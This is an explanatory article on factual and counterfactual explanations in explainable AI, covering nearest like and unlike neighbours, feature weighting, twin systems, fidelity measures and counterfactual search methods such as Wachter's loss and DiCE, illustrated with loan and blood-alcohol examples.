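# Counterfactual and factual explanations in explainable AI: nearest unlike and nearest like cases

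## What are factual and counterfactual explanations?

Factual and counterfactual explanations explain an AI system's decision by comparing it with another case. A factual explanation presents a similar case that had the same outcome. A counterfactual explanation presents a similar case that had a different outcome, or describes what changes to the input would have changed the outcome. Both belong to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people.

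*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) uses the stock example of a bank's system that rejects a loan application. A factual explanation would be that an earlier customer with the same salary was also refused a loan of that size, while a counterfactual explanation would be that a request for a slightly smaller loan would have succeeded. Work of this kind has traditionally used factual cases, but since about 2018 many researchers have argued that counterfactuals explain better.

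### Classifiers, boundaries and case bases

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as "approve" and "deny". Each input is a list of features (income, age, gender and so on), and the classifier usually learns how to sort from past examples, called its training data. If there are only two features, the inputs and their classes can be drawn on a graph. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, do this for a loan model that uses only age and income. Each possible applicant is a point, and a line separates the applicants the model approves from those it denies. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's output switches from one class to another. A 39-year-old with an income of $32,000 is on the "deny" side. A raise of $8,000 would move her to the "approve" side, so "39 years old, $40,000" is a counterfactual for her application. Real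 models often use dozens of features, which makes the boundary impossible to draw.

Some classifiers are simple enough for a person to read directly, but neural networks and large collections of decision trees generally are not. Researchers explain these opaque models post hoc, meaning that a separate method explains a decision after the model has made it, without changing the model. Many post hoc methods work only by feeding the model inputs and observing its outputs.

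The other ingredient is a collection of past examples, called a case base. Each example, or case, consists of feature values and an outcome. *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) uses a case base of 127 people who were in Dublin pubs on one evening in February 2005. Each case gives a person's weight and gender, how long they had been drinking, how many units of alcohol they had drunk, and what they had last eaten. The outcome is the class "over the limit" if the person's breathalyser reading was 36 or above, and "under the limit" if it was lower.

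Case-based reasoning (CBR) solves new problems by retrieving similar past cases and adapting them. A case-based classifier for the Dublin data would take a new drinker, find the most similar people in the case base and predict the most common outcome among them. It can then show the user the cases that determined the prediction. An opaque model has no such cases, but a designer can pair it with a case-based system that supplies them. Keane and Smyth assume this arrangement, which they call a twin system.

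### The nearest like and unlike neighbours

The input whose decision needs explaining is the query case. The nearest like neighbour (NLN) is the stored case closest to the query among those with the same outcome. The nearest unlike neighbour (NUN) is the stored case closest to the query among those with a different outcome. Write q for the query, C for the case base, y(c) for the outcome of a case c, and d(q, c) for the distance between the query and that case, a number that grows as the two become less alike. Then:

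NLN(q) = arg min d(q, c), over all c in C with y(c) = y(q)

NUN(q) = arg min d(q, c), over all c in C with y(c) ≠ y(q)

Here "arg min" means the case with the smallest distance. Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues (2021) write the NUN this way in *DisCERN*. The two searches use the same case base and the same distance, and differ only in the condition on the outcome. Cummins and Bridge used the older names "nearest hit" and "nearest miss" for the same pair, and also found both with a single measure of similarity.

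The distance between two cases has to combine different kinds of features, such as weight in kilograms and gender. Brughmans and colleagues calculate a difference for each feature and add them up. For a categorical feature, the difference is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they do not. For a numerical feature, it is the gap between the values divided by the feature's range in the data.

### A drinker and three cases

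The most common example in this literature is about drink-driving. It goes back to Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey's *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (2003), for which they built a case-based system to predict blood-alcohol level. In Keane and Smyth's version, a man at a party asks an imaginary app, DeepDrink, whether he may drive home, and it predicts that he is over the limit. The table shows his details beside two counterfactual cases, with the changed values in bold.

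| Feature | Query case | "Good" counterfactual | "Bad" counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Duration of drinking | 1 hour | **1.5 hours** | **3 hours** |
| Gender | Male | Male | **Female** |
| Meal | Empty stomach | Empty stomach | **Full** |
| Units of alcohol | 6 | 6 | **6.5** |
| Outcome | Over the limit | Under the limit | Under the limit |

From a factual case, the same man would learn that someone with a similar profile was also over the limit when the police tested them. This evidence for the verdict comes from something that happened. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, count this as the great strength of explaining by cases, because in most applications nobody disputes that the past case is true. They expect people who distrust an opaque model to find such evidence more convincing than an abstract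 rule. But the factual case does not show the man what would have put him under the limit.

In the "good" counterfactual, another man of the same weight, also on an empty stomach, drank the same six units over an hour and a half and was under the limit. Keane and Smyth infer from this case that if the drinker stopped for 30 minutes, he could be under the limit too. The inference is slightly loose, because the man in the stored case spread his drinks over the 90 minutes rather than drinking six units in an hour and then waiting.

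The "bad" counterfactual is equally true but much harder to use. It describes a woman who had eaten a full meal and drunk slightly more over three hours. She differs from the drinker in four features, so the drinker cannot tell which ones mattered. Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual good if it differs from the query in at most two features.

Researchers compare counterfactuals on sparsity, proximity and plausibility. Sparsity is how few features differ from the query. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the query under the chosen distance. Plausibility is whether it describes something that could occur in the domain. Suppose drinking times in the case base span five hours and amounts span 20 units. Under the rule of Brughmans and colleagues, the good counterfactual is at a distance of 0.5/5 = 0.1 from the query. The bad one is at 2/5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5/20 = 2.425, mostly because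 gender and the meal differ.

In this example the sparser case is also the nearer one, but that is not always so. Wiratunga and colleagues describe a drinker who weighs 80 kg and last ate 90 minutes ago. In their counterfactual, the model would have put him under the limit if he had weighed 81 kg and eaten 92 minutes ago. This counterfactual is very close to the query because both changes are tiny, but it is less sparse than the half-hour change in the table because it changes two features. It is also poor advice. Neither distance nor the number of changed features determines whether a counterfactual offers recourse, meaning something a person can do to obtain a different decision.

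Implausible counterfactuals are easier to spot. For the loan model of age and income, Brughmans and colleagues give the example of an applicant who could in principle cross the decision boundary by waiting until the age of 140.

### Counterfactuals as statements

A counterfactual explanation need not come as a case. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell define it as a statement with a fixed form, which Keane and Smyth take over with small changes of notation. In paraphrase:

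The model gave score y because the variables V had the values v₁, v₂, and so on. If the values had been v₁′, v₂′, and so on, with everything else the same, the model would have given score y′.

For the drinker, y is "over the limit", V is the duration of drinking, the actual value is one hour, the alternative is an hour and a half, and y′ is "under the limit". Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. V can hold several variables, so both the "good" and the "bad" counterfactual fit the form. The definition therefore needs a way to choose among the many statements that satisfy it. Wachter and colleagues borrow the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy, by which the ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible. They add that several different counterfactuals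 may help a person more than the closest one, for instance when the smallest change involves something the person cannot alter.

A counterfactual explanation is about the model, not the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would trust her less" correctly explains his belief, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, a true counterfactual about a blood-alcohol model shows what the model's output depends on, but not necessarily what the alcohol level in a person's body depends on.

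### Real cases and invented ones

Researchers call a counterfactual native if it is a real case from the data, like the good counterfactual in the table, and synthetic if it is a new data point made by an algorithm, as the £45,000 applicant may be. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) uses "native" for a past case paired with a nearby unlike neighbour. An algorithm can make a synthetic counterfactual by, for example, adjusting the query's values until the model's output changes while keeping the adjustments small. Every NUN is native by definition, but many counterfactuals are not NUNs. The 81 kg drinker falls between native and synthetic. The method of Wiratunga and colleagues copies values from a real unlike neighbour into the query, one feature at a time, until the class changes, so the values are real but their combination may be new.

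According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), the earliest methods searched the dataset for nearest unlike neighbours (NUNs), which works only if the dataset contains one that is close enough. Wachter and colleagues avoided this limitation by generating synthetic points, which may not be valid data.

### Recorded outcomes and predicted ones

The word "outcome" in the definitions of the NLN and the NUN is ambiguous. A stored case has both a recorded outcome, such as a breathalyser reading, and a predicted outcome, which the model gives when it receives the case's features. The query usually has only a prediction. An example from Nugent and Cunningham includes both kinds of outcome. Their neural network predicted a blood-alcohol level of 12 for an 85 kg man who drank 4.9 units in an hour after lunch. The explanation was a past case with a recorded level of 14,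 a man of 80 kg whose other details were the same.

When the outcomes are classes instead of numbers, the ambiguity can change which case a system presents. Suppose the breathalyser put a drinker under the limit, but the model wrongly predicts that he is over it. If the model also predicts that the query is over the limit, the drinker is an unlike neighbour by his recorded result but a like neighbour by his predicted one. He would be a misleading counterfactual explanation of the model, because changing the query's values to his would not change the model's output.

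Researchers define the nearest unlike neighbour (NUN) in different ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines it as the closest training point for which the model's prediction differs from its prediction for the query, regardless of that point's recorded outcome. Brughmans and colleagues also require the model's prediction for the neighbour to match the neighbour's recorded outcome. The two definitions agree for cases the model predicts correctly, and Wiratunga and colleagues assume correct predictions in their experiments.

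### Another meaning of "factual"

In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) define factual explanations as those that cite past cases with similar inputs and the same outcome. In their example of a driver fined for running a red light, a factual explanation cites similar drivers who were also fined, while a counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have prevented the fine. They also describe semi-factual explanations, which identify facts that could have been different without changing the outcome.

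Some papers, however, use "factual explanation" to mean a list of important features. The usual term for such a list is feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each feature contributed to an output. Two widely used attribution methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the query, collects the model's outputs for them and fits a simple linear model whose weights serve as the scores. SHAP, which borrows from game theory, averages how much the prediction changes when a feature is added to different subsets of the others. Nugent and Cunningham's system gives its user both an attribution and a factual case. For the 85 kg drinker, it ranks the features (amount, duration, gender, weight, meal) and then presents the 80 kg man as the factual case. If an experiment finds that counterfactuals beat feature attributions labelled "factual", that is not evidence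 that they beat similar cases.

### The three claimed advantages

Keane and Smyth summarize the supporters' argument for counterfactuals in three claims. The technical claim is that counterfactuals are easy to generate, because an algorithm can vary the features of the query until the class changes. The psychological claim is that they are much more informative about causes than factual explanations. In the party example, the drinker learns that the time he spent drinking made the difference, and also learns something he can act on. The legal claim is that counterfactual explanations comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which contains rules on automated decisions about individuals.

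## How does a system find the nearest like and unlike cases?

A system can find both neighbours in one search through the case base. It compares the query with every stored case, in five steps:

1. Scale the features, so that a gap in income and a gap in years of employment become comparable.
2. Weight the features, so that gaps in the important ones count for more.
3. Add up the weighted gaps to get each case's distance from the query.
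4. Split the cases into those that share the query's outcome and those that do not.
5. Return the closest case in each group. These are the NLN and the NUN.

For numerical features, the first three steps come down to one formula:

d(q, c) = w₁|q₁ − c₁|/s₁ + w₂|q₂ − c₂|/s₂ + …

Here q₁ and c₁ are the values of the first feature in the query and the stored case, s₁ is that feature's scale, and w₁ is its weight. Somebody has to choose the scales and weights, and that choice can change which case the user sees.

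### A refused loan and four past cases

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant who has an income of 40, wants a loan of 20 (both in thousands of pounds) and has been employed for 2 years. The case base holds four earlier applicants. The scales are 10 for income, 5 for the loan and 2 for years employed, and every weight starts at 1. Case A differs from the query only by 2 in income, so its distance is 2/10 = 0.2. Case C differs by 15 in income and by 4 years of employment, so its distance is 15/10 + 4/2 = 3.5.

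| Case | Income | Loan | Years employed | Outcome | Distance, equal weights | Distance, loan weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 20 | 2 | Refused | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 40 | 15 | 2 | Granted | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 55 | 20 | 6 | Granted | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| D | 35 | 22 | 1 | Refused | 1.4 | 2.6 |

With equal weights, the NLN is A and the NUN is B. The applicant learns that the bank also refused someone who earned slightly more, and that it granted a loan of 15 to someone with the same income and employment. With a loan weight of 4, A is still the NLN, but B's distance rises to 4.0. C borrowed the amount the applicant wants, so its distance stays at 3.5 and it becomes the NUN. The applicant now learns that someone with an income of 55 and six years of employment got the full 20, but no longer learns that the bank granted a smaller loan. The switch happens when the loan's weight passes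 3.5, even though the cases and the bank's decision stay the same.

A heavy weight on a feature also favours cases whose value for that feature is close to the query's. This makes sense for the NLN, because a like case should match the applicant on whatever mattered most. It is more doubtful for the NUN. If the size of the loan matters most to the bank, asking for less may be the easiest way to get a different answer, but the heavy weight ranks cases with smaller loans lower.

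### Scales, categories and kinds of distance

Without scaling, the choice of units implicitly weights the features. If the bank stored loans in pounds and incomes in thousands of pounds, B's smaller loan would count as a gap of 5,000 and C's higher income as a gap of only 15. C would be the NUN by a wide margin, purely because of the units.

In *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, Bridge and Cummins (2005) divide each gap by the feature's range, as Brughmans and colleagues do. This is simple, but one very rich applicant can widen the range of incomes and so shrink the scaled income gaps between all the other applicants. Wachter and colleagues instead divide by the median absolute deviation, in a distance that Keane and Smyth reproduce. This deviation is the median gap between a feature's values and their median, and one extreme value hardly changes it.

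Counting every mismatch between categories as a complete difference loses information when the categories have an order. In the Dublin drinking data, the last meal is "none", "snack", "lunch" or "full". Bridge and Cummins point out that "none" is closer to "snack" than to "lunch", and suggest similarities of 2/3 and 1/3 for these pairs instead of 0 for both.

The order of the cases also depends on how the gaps are added up. Euclidean distance squares the gaps, adds them and takes the square root, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones. With equal weights, it puts D (0.81) closer to the loan applicant than B (1.0), while the plain sum puts B closer (1.0 against 1.4). The NLN and NUN happen to stay the same here.

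Equal weights are still common. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the NUN as their counterfactual, on the grounds that a real case is always realistic. They measure Euclidean distance with every feature weighted equally. For a user test in *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson also used equal weights to retrieve the nearest drinker on each side of the legal limit.

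### When the nearest unlike case is a stray

A single odd case can change the NUN. For example, the case base might also include a fifth applicant, E, with an income of 41, a loan of 20 and 2 years of employment, whose application the bank granted. E is only 0.1 from the query, so E replaces B as the NUN, and the explanation is now that another £1,000 of income would have been enough. But the bank refused A, who earned even more than E. E's record may contain a clerical error, or the bank may have known something about E that the case base does not record.

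Bridge and Cummins noticed this problem in classifiers that let several neighbours vote, where one stray case cannot outvote the others but can still be the nearest unlike case. They propose adding the condition that the query must be closer to its nearest like neighbour than the unlike case is. Here the nearest like neighbour is A, and the query is 0.2 from it. E is only 0.1 from A, so it fails the test. B is 1.2 from A, so it passes and becomes the NUN again.

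They also discuss cleaning the case base beforehand by deleting cases whose neighbours mostly have a different outcome, but warn that this can delete unusual but correct cases. The same worry applies to their extra condition, because if E was a genuine decision, the bank did once grant a loan to someone almost identical to the applicant. Splitting the cases by the model's predictions instead of their recorded outcomes would also remove E if the model would refuse E.

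### What goes wrong with raw similarity

Equal weights are appropriate only if all features matter equally to the model, which is rare. Suppose the bank's model ignores years of employment. An earlier applicant who matches the query on income and loan but worked ten years longer is still 10/2 = 5 units away, further than anyone in the table. The search will rank someone with the same number of years and a rather different income as nearer. That person may seem comparable even though years of employment played no part in the model's refusal of the loan.

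Nugent and Cunningham use a diagram of a problem with two features to show that the nearest case depends on how the features are weighted. When both features count equally, one past case is nearest to the query. The model depends more on the second feature, and when the distance reflects this, a different case is nearest.

Splitting the cases by outcome can hide the mistake, because the search will return a nearest like neighbour (NLN) even if nearly all the closest cases had the opposite outcome. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) compared a neural network's predictions on a dataset of nursery-school applications with the nearest case under equal weights. For 21% of the test queries, the nearest case belonged to a different class from the one the network predicted. A system that filtered by outcome would have skipped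 that case and presented a more distant one as the NLN, with no sign that anything was wrong.

Even better weights give only the size of a feature's influence, not its direction. Nugent and Cunningham relay a warning from David McSherry, another CBR researcher, that a value the two cases share may count against the outcome. If two refused applicants both have long employment records, a reader might think this was a reason for the refusals, when it was a point in both applicants' favour. The system therefore has to provide the direction separately.

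### Taking the weights from a neural network

If the neighbours are meant to explain a model, the feature weights should come from that model. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, make this part of the definition of a twin system. The case-based system works on the same dataset as the network and retrieves explanatory cases using a description of what the network has learned, usually in the form of feature weights. In their example, a network predicts house prices, and its twin retrieves houses that sold for similar prices and are similar in the features the network relies on.

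The oldest way to get the weights is to set one feature at a time to zero, measure how much the network's prediction changes, and average the change over the whole training set. Shin and colleagues in South Korea used this method from about 1999. It produces global weights, which are the same for every query.

Global weights fail when a feature matters for some cases and not for others. Nugent and Cunningham give the example of blood alcohol after someone stops drinking. The level rises while the body absorbs the alcohol and then falls, so an extra half hour raises it early on, lowers it later and hardly affects it around the peak. No single weight for time is therefore right for all drinkers.

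One solution is to calculate local feature weights for each query, in much the same way that LIME later calculated feature attributions. The system fits a linear model to altered copies of the query, counting the closest copies most, and uses the size of each coefficient as that feature's weight in the search.

Local weights describe what happens close to the query, where a good NLN should be, but the NUN may be much further away. For a drinker at the peak of the blood-alcohol curve, the curve is almost flat, so time gets a weight near zero, even though waiting several hours would bring the level down. A search with those weights would treat a man who had waited four hours as hardly different from one who had not waited.

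Kenny and Keane's own method, COLE, compares contributions. The contribution of a feature is how much it added to or subtracted from the model's output for a particular case. In a linear model this is easy to calculate:

contribution of feature i = wᵢ × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the feature's value and wᵢ is the model's coefficient for it. The gap between two cases' contributions is then wᵢ times the gap between their values. So for a linear model, comparing contributions is the same as comparing values with the model's coefficients as weights, and a feature that the model ignores drops out.

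A neural network has no fixed coefficient for each feature, because a feature's influence changes from one region of the data to another. COLE therefore estimates each feature's contribution separately for every training case and for the query. It uses existing attribution techniques, such as DeepLIFT, which work backwards through the network's layers to divide its output among the inputs. COLE then searches for the training cases whose contributions are most like the query's.

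Individual pixels in an image mean little, so the twin uses features the network has learned from them. Most other methods compare activations, meaning how strongly each learned feature is present in the two images. The twin compares contributions, which also account for how strongly each feature is connected to the predicted class, as Keane, Kenny and colleagues explain in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021). For example, two photographs may share a prominent background that has no effect on the prediction. A search by activations would count this as a similarity, while a search by contributions would mostly ignore it.

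Kenny and Keane give examples of both kinds of case from handwritten digits. Their network misclassified a "6" as a "0", and the three nearest like cases in the training data were labelled "0" but looked like sixes, which makes the error understandable. For a "4" that the network classified correctly, the nearest unlike case was a "9", which differs from a "4" mainly in the stroke that closes the top.

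The method needs little computation. On a laptop, calculating the contributions took around 40 seconds for about 67,000 board-game positions with 126 features, and nearly two hours for 60,000 colour images. The system does this only once. After that, each query took under 30 seconds to weight and under 0.05 seconds to match with cases.

### How researchers measure fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the twin follows the network it is supposed to explain. To measure it, Kenny and Keane let the retrieved neighbours vote on the class of each test query, then calculate the fraction of queries where the result matches the network's prediction. A score of 1 means the two always agree.

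The experiment used datasets on which an unweighted search predicted relatively poorly and a network did better, so that good weights would have room to help. It also excluded training cases that the network misclassified, because a neighbour's recorded class could otherwise disagree with the network however good the weights were. The table gives the average agreement over seven datasets.

| Source of the weights | Mean agreement |
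|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.911 |
| Global: set each feature to zero | 0.944 |
| Global: shift each feature up and down | 0.949 |
| Global: read off the network's connections | 0.954 (four datasets) |
| Local: linear model around the query | 0.933 |
| Contributions: layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.979 |
| Contributions: integrated gradients | 0.987 |
| Contributions: DeepLIFT | 0.990 |

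Contributions did clearly better than the rest. The linear model around the query scored below all three global methods, so weights do not help just by being local. The score for the network's connections is less impressive than it looks because it covers only four datasets, on which equal weights already reached 0.947.

The benefit of weighting features varied widely between datasets. For the nursery-school applications, DeepLIFT raised agreement from 0.790 to 1.000. For census data on adults' incomes, it raised agreement only from 0.987 to 0.991, so equal weights would have done almost as well. On breast cancer data, the weights found by setting features to zero lowered agreement from 0.895 to 0.877.

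In a second experiment, on images, the average rose from 0.849 with activations to 0.996 with DeepLIFT contributions. The gap was widest for the most complex network, which scored 0.705 with activations and 0.984 with contributions. Kenny (2022) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example*, that twin systems have the highest fidelity of the nearest-neighbour methods he compared.

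These numbers may partly reflect how COLE calculates contributions. When the network has a separate output for each class, COLE calculates a case's contributions towards the class that the network has already predicted for it. The search therefore compares values that depend on the prediction the neighbours are supposed to reproduce, which probably makes agreement easier. In the first experiment, all three datasets with this kind of network reached 1.000 with DeepLIFT. This dependence cannot fully explain the results, because agreement on the breast cancer data, where the network had a single output, also rose from 0.895 to 0.983.

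Removing the misclassified cases also inflated the scores. When Kenny and Keane repeated the experiments with those cases included, agreement fell, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

Agreement also mostly tests like neighbours, because it is high when the cases around a query have the class that the network predicts. A twin could score 1.000 and still retrieve a nearest unlike neighbour that makes a poor counterfactual. Agreement does not measure whether the cases help anyone, and Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers on twin systems with adequate user tests.

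### Precedents for both sides

Lawyers argued from both kinds of case long before the current interest in counterfactuals. Prajescu and Confalonieri note that in common law they cite similar precedents with the same outcome and similar ones with a different outcome. Some of the earliest research on CBR tried to reproduce this way of arguing. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2005) describes HYPO, which Ashley and Rissland developed in the 1980s for trade secret disputes, as the first true CBR system for law.

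Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, demonstrate HYPO on a real dispute. Crown Industries had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors, and accused a competitor, Kawneer, of misappropriating its secrets. Crown had itself revealed information about the device to outsiders. HYPO builds an argument in three moves:

- For Kawneer, it cites *Midland-Ross*, in which the company that complained had also disclosed its secrets, and lost.
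- For Crown, it replies that the company in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders, far more than Crown did. It then cites *Data General*, in which the complaining company won despite telling 6,000.
- For Kawneer again, it answers that the outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secrets, and Crown's had not.

The court decided for Kawneer and cited *Midland-Ross*. In hindsight, *Midland-Ross* was a like case and *Data General* an unlike one. But HYPO did not have the outcome, so it searched for the best precedents for each side. It ranked precedents by which legally important aspects they shared with the dispute, such as the disclosure of secrets, rather than by a numerical distance. Rissland and colleagues add that similarity in law can depend on a person's viewpoint and desired outcome, which a fixed set of weights cannot capture.

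HYPO could also change the facts of a case. If the outsiders had promised Crown confidentiality, *Data General* would have become the closest precedent and Crown's position would have been much stronger. This resembles a modern counterfactual explanation, though HYPO showed only that Crown's argument would improve, not that Crown would win. Ashley and Rissland already expected human experts to explain a conclusion by pointing to features that, if different, would have changed it. Later legal AI systems also used counterexamples. IBP, one of HYPO's successors, predicts which side should win each issue in a case and then tries to explain away the precedents that favor the other side.

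### From a measure of confidence to an explanation

The term "nearest unlike neighbour" comes from another line of research, on nearest-neighbour classifiers. Researchers had already used the concept to design these classifiers when Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, turned it into a measure of confidence. Comparing this measure with a threshold set by the user determines whether the classifier's decision is acceptable.

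The loan example shows how an unlike case can help judge how safe a decision is. The nearest granted loan, B, is five times as far from the applicant as the nearest refusal, which suggests that the refusal is fairly safe. If E belongs in the case base, a granted loan is closer than any refusal, and the decision looks doubtful. A stray case like E can therefore be a useful warning, even though it spoils a counterfactual explanation. Only the distance to the unlike case matters here, so nobody needs to see the case itself.

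Researchers who wanted to explain decisions mostly worked with like cases. Keane and Kenny trace the first true twin systems to 1999, when Shin and Park in South Korea and Caruana and colleagues in the United States independently published one each. Caruana's group explained a network's predictions of pneumonia deaths by looking for past patients who produced similar activity inside it. The idea then spread slowly. Of the 90 papers that Keane and Kenny read in full, only 34 described true twin systems, covering 21 different systems.

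In the 2000s, researchers in Ireland began to doubt that the nearest like case was always the best one to present. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, argue that a system should select cases for how useful they are as explanations. Bridge and Cummins used the nearest unlike case only to help find a more convincing like case, closer to the decision boundary.

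In 2020, Keane and Smyth found few CBR papers that seriously considered NUNs as explanations. They identified a small group that discussed NUNs in that context, but more as indicators of confidence near the boundary. Gates and colleagues, however, describe an earlier user study in which Doyle and colleagues showed people NUNs as counterexamples. In 2019, Keane and Kenny listed counterfactual cases and NUNs among the ideas for twin systems that needed more work. In 2021, Keane and colleagues widened the definition of a twin system to include them.

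## How is a counterfactual made when no past case will do?

The search for a nearest unlike neighbour (NUN) always returns a case, but that case may differ from the query on too many features to explain much. To check how common this problem is, Keane and Smyth took 20 datasets that CBR researchers often use, paired each case with every case of a different class, and counted the features on which the two differed. They allow a good counterfactual at most two differences. In 19 of the datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs met that limit, and in the other, the blood-alcohol data, 1.5% did. In 15 datasets, more than 99% of the pairs differed on more than four features.

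When the case base has no suitable counterfactual, a system can generate one. Some methods search for a new point near the query that changes the model's output. Others combine values from real cases.

### How scarce are good counterfactuals?

The share of good pairs overstates the shortage, because each query needs only one good partner. Suppose a case base holds 500 refused and 500 granted loan applications, which form 250,000 unlike pairs. If each refused application closely resembles just one granted application, only 500 of the pairs (0.2%) are good, but every refused applicant can still receive a good counterfactual.

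The number of good counterfactuals also depends on how close two values must be to match. Keane and Smyth required exact matches, so two sea snails in the Abalone dataset that weighed almost the same counted as different in weight. Under this rule, about 0% of the dataset's 15.6 million pairs were good. When they treated values within a tolerance of 0.02 as equal, just over 20% of the cases had a good counterfactual.

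Good counterfactuals remain scarce even with a tolerance. In a dataset on liver disorders, only 4% of cases had one at a slightly looser tolerance of 0.025. A tolerance can also hide a difference that changes the decision. If a bank grants loans only to people who earn at least £45,000, incomes of £44,900 and £45,000 would be treated as the same even though they lead to different decisions.

### Searching for the smallest change

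Wachter and colleagues make a synthetic counterfactual by minimizing a loss, a number that is lower for better candidates:

L = λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the query, x′ is the candidate counterfactual, f(x′) is the model's numerical output for the candidate, and y′ is the target output. The first term penalizes a candidate for missing the target, and the second penalizes it for being far from the query. λ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second. The distance d is the sum of scaled gaps from the previous section, with each feature's gap scaled by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD).

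The search resembles the training of a neural network, in which an optimizer adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors on fixed examples. In the search, the optimizer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the example.

The loan applicant from the previous section shows what λ does. He has an income of 40, wants a loan of 20 and has been in his job for 2 years. Suppose the bank's model follows this rule:

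Grant the loan if income − 2 × loan + 5 × years is at least 15.

The rule reproduces the outcomes of all four earlier applicants. The new applicant scores 40 − 40 + 10 = 10, which is 5 too low. Let the target be 15, and let the MADs be the scales used before: 10 for income, 5 for the loan and 2 for years.

If λ is 0.01, the loss is lowest at the applicant's own values, because any change increases the distance term by more than it reduces the first term. The best candidate scores 12.5 when λ is 0.02, 14.5 when it is 0.1, and 14.95 when it is 1. The search therefore raises λ step by step, solving the problem again each time, until the output is close enough to the target. A score of 14.95 is still a refusal, so a designer would set the target slightly above 15.

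For complicated models, an optimizer can get stuck at a point that is better than nearby points but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result.

### A three-way tie

At a score of exactly 15, the loan applicant has three equally close counterfactuals that change a single feature:

| Change | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
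| Loan of 17.5 instead of 20 | 40 − 35 + 10 = 15 | 2.5/5 = 0.5 |
| Income of 45 instead of 40 | 45 − 40 + 10 = 15 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| 3 years in the job instead of 2 | 40 − 40 + 15 = 15 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

All three are half as far away as the nearest unlike neighbour, B, which is at a distance of 1.0. But they amount to very different advice: borrow less, earn more or wait a year. The loss does not distinguish among them, so the random starting point may determine which one the applicant sees. Mixtures of these changes tie as well. For example, an income of 42.5 with a loan of 18.75 also scores 15 at a distance of 0.5.

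The tie is exact because the example uses round numbers, but it also depends on how the distance adds up the gaps. Under Euclidean distance, the closest counterfactual changes every feature a little, to an income of 41.67, a loan of 19.17 and 2.33 years. Its distance is 0.29, against 0.5 for each single change, but it is also the least sparse.

Wachter and colleagues found similar effects with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for input values that would have given each student an average prediction. With squared Euclidean distance and no scaling, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data contain only 0 for white and 1 for Black. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6 for students whose real averages ran from 2.4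 to 3.7.

With the MAD-scaled sum, the counterfactuals left the grade averages unchanged and altered only the exam score and, for the Black students, race. One Black student with an exam score of 28 would have received an average prediction if he or she had scored 33.5 and been white. This is useful evidence that the network's predictions depend on race, though the student cannot act on it.

The plain sum tends to produce sparse counterfactuals but does not guarantee them. Keane and Smyth cite tests in which many counterfactuals from this kind of search changed more than four features.

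### Offering several counterfactuals

One response to the tie is to show the applicant more than one option. Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the different results that the random starts produce. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, instead search for a whole set at once. Their method, DiCE, minimizes a loss with three parts:

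loss = average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the query − λ₂ × diversity

To measure diversity, DiCE builds a table with a row and a column for each counterfactual. The entry for two counterfactuals at a distance δ from each other is 1/(1 + δ), and diversity is the determinant of the table. For a set of two, this comes to:

diversity = 1 − 1/(1 + δ)²

Two identical counterfactuals have a diversity of 0. In the loan example, loans of 17.5 and 17 are 0.1 apart, so their diversity is 0.17. The loan of 17.5 and the income of 45 are 1.0 apart, so their diversity is 0.75. DiCE would therefore tend to return one counterfactual with a smaller loan and another with a higher income, rather than two with slightly smaller loans.

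Making counterfactuals more diverse usually moves them further from the original case. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. With those weights and the loan example's distance measure, both granted applications in the best pair are 0.5 from the applicant. Doubling the diversity weight λ₂ would move both to 0.76, so the applicant would have to make larger changes than the bank requires.

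DiCE also replaces the squared error in the earlier formula, which is lowest when the output equals the target exactly. With squared error, if the target is full confidence in "approve", the search keeps adjusting the candidate long after the decision has changed. DiCE stops penalizing a candidate's output once it is safely past the threshold. After the search, it tries to restore slightly changed numerical features to their original values, as long as the decision stays changed. Users can also limit a feature's range or keep it fixed.

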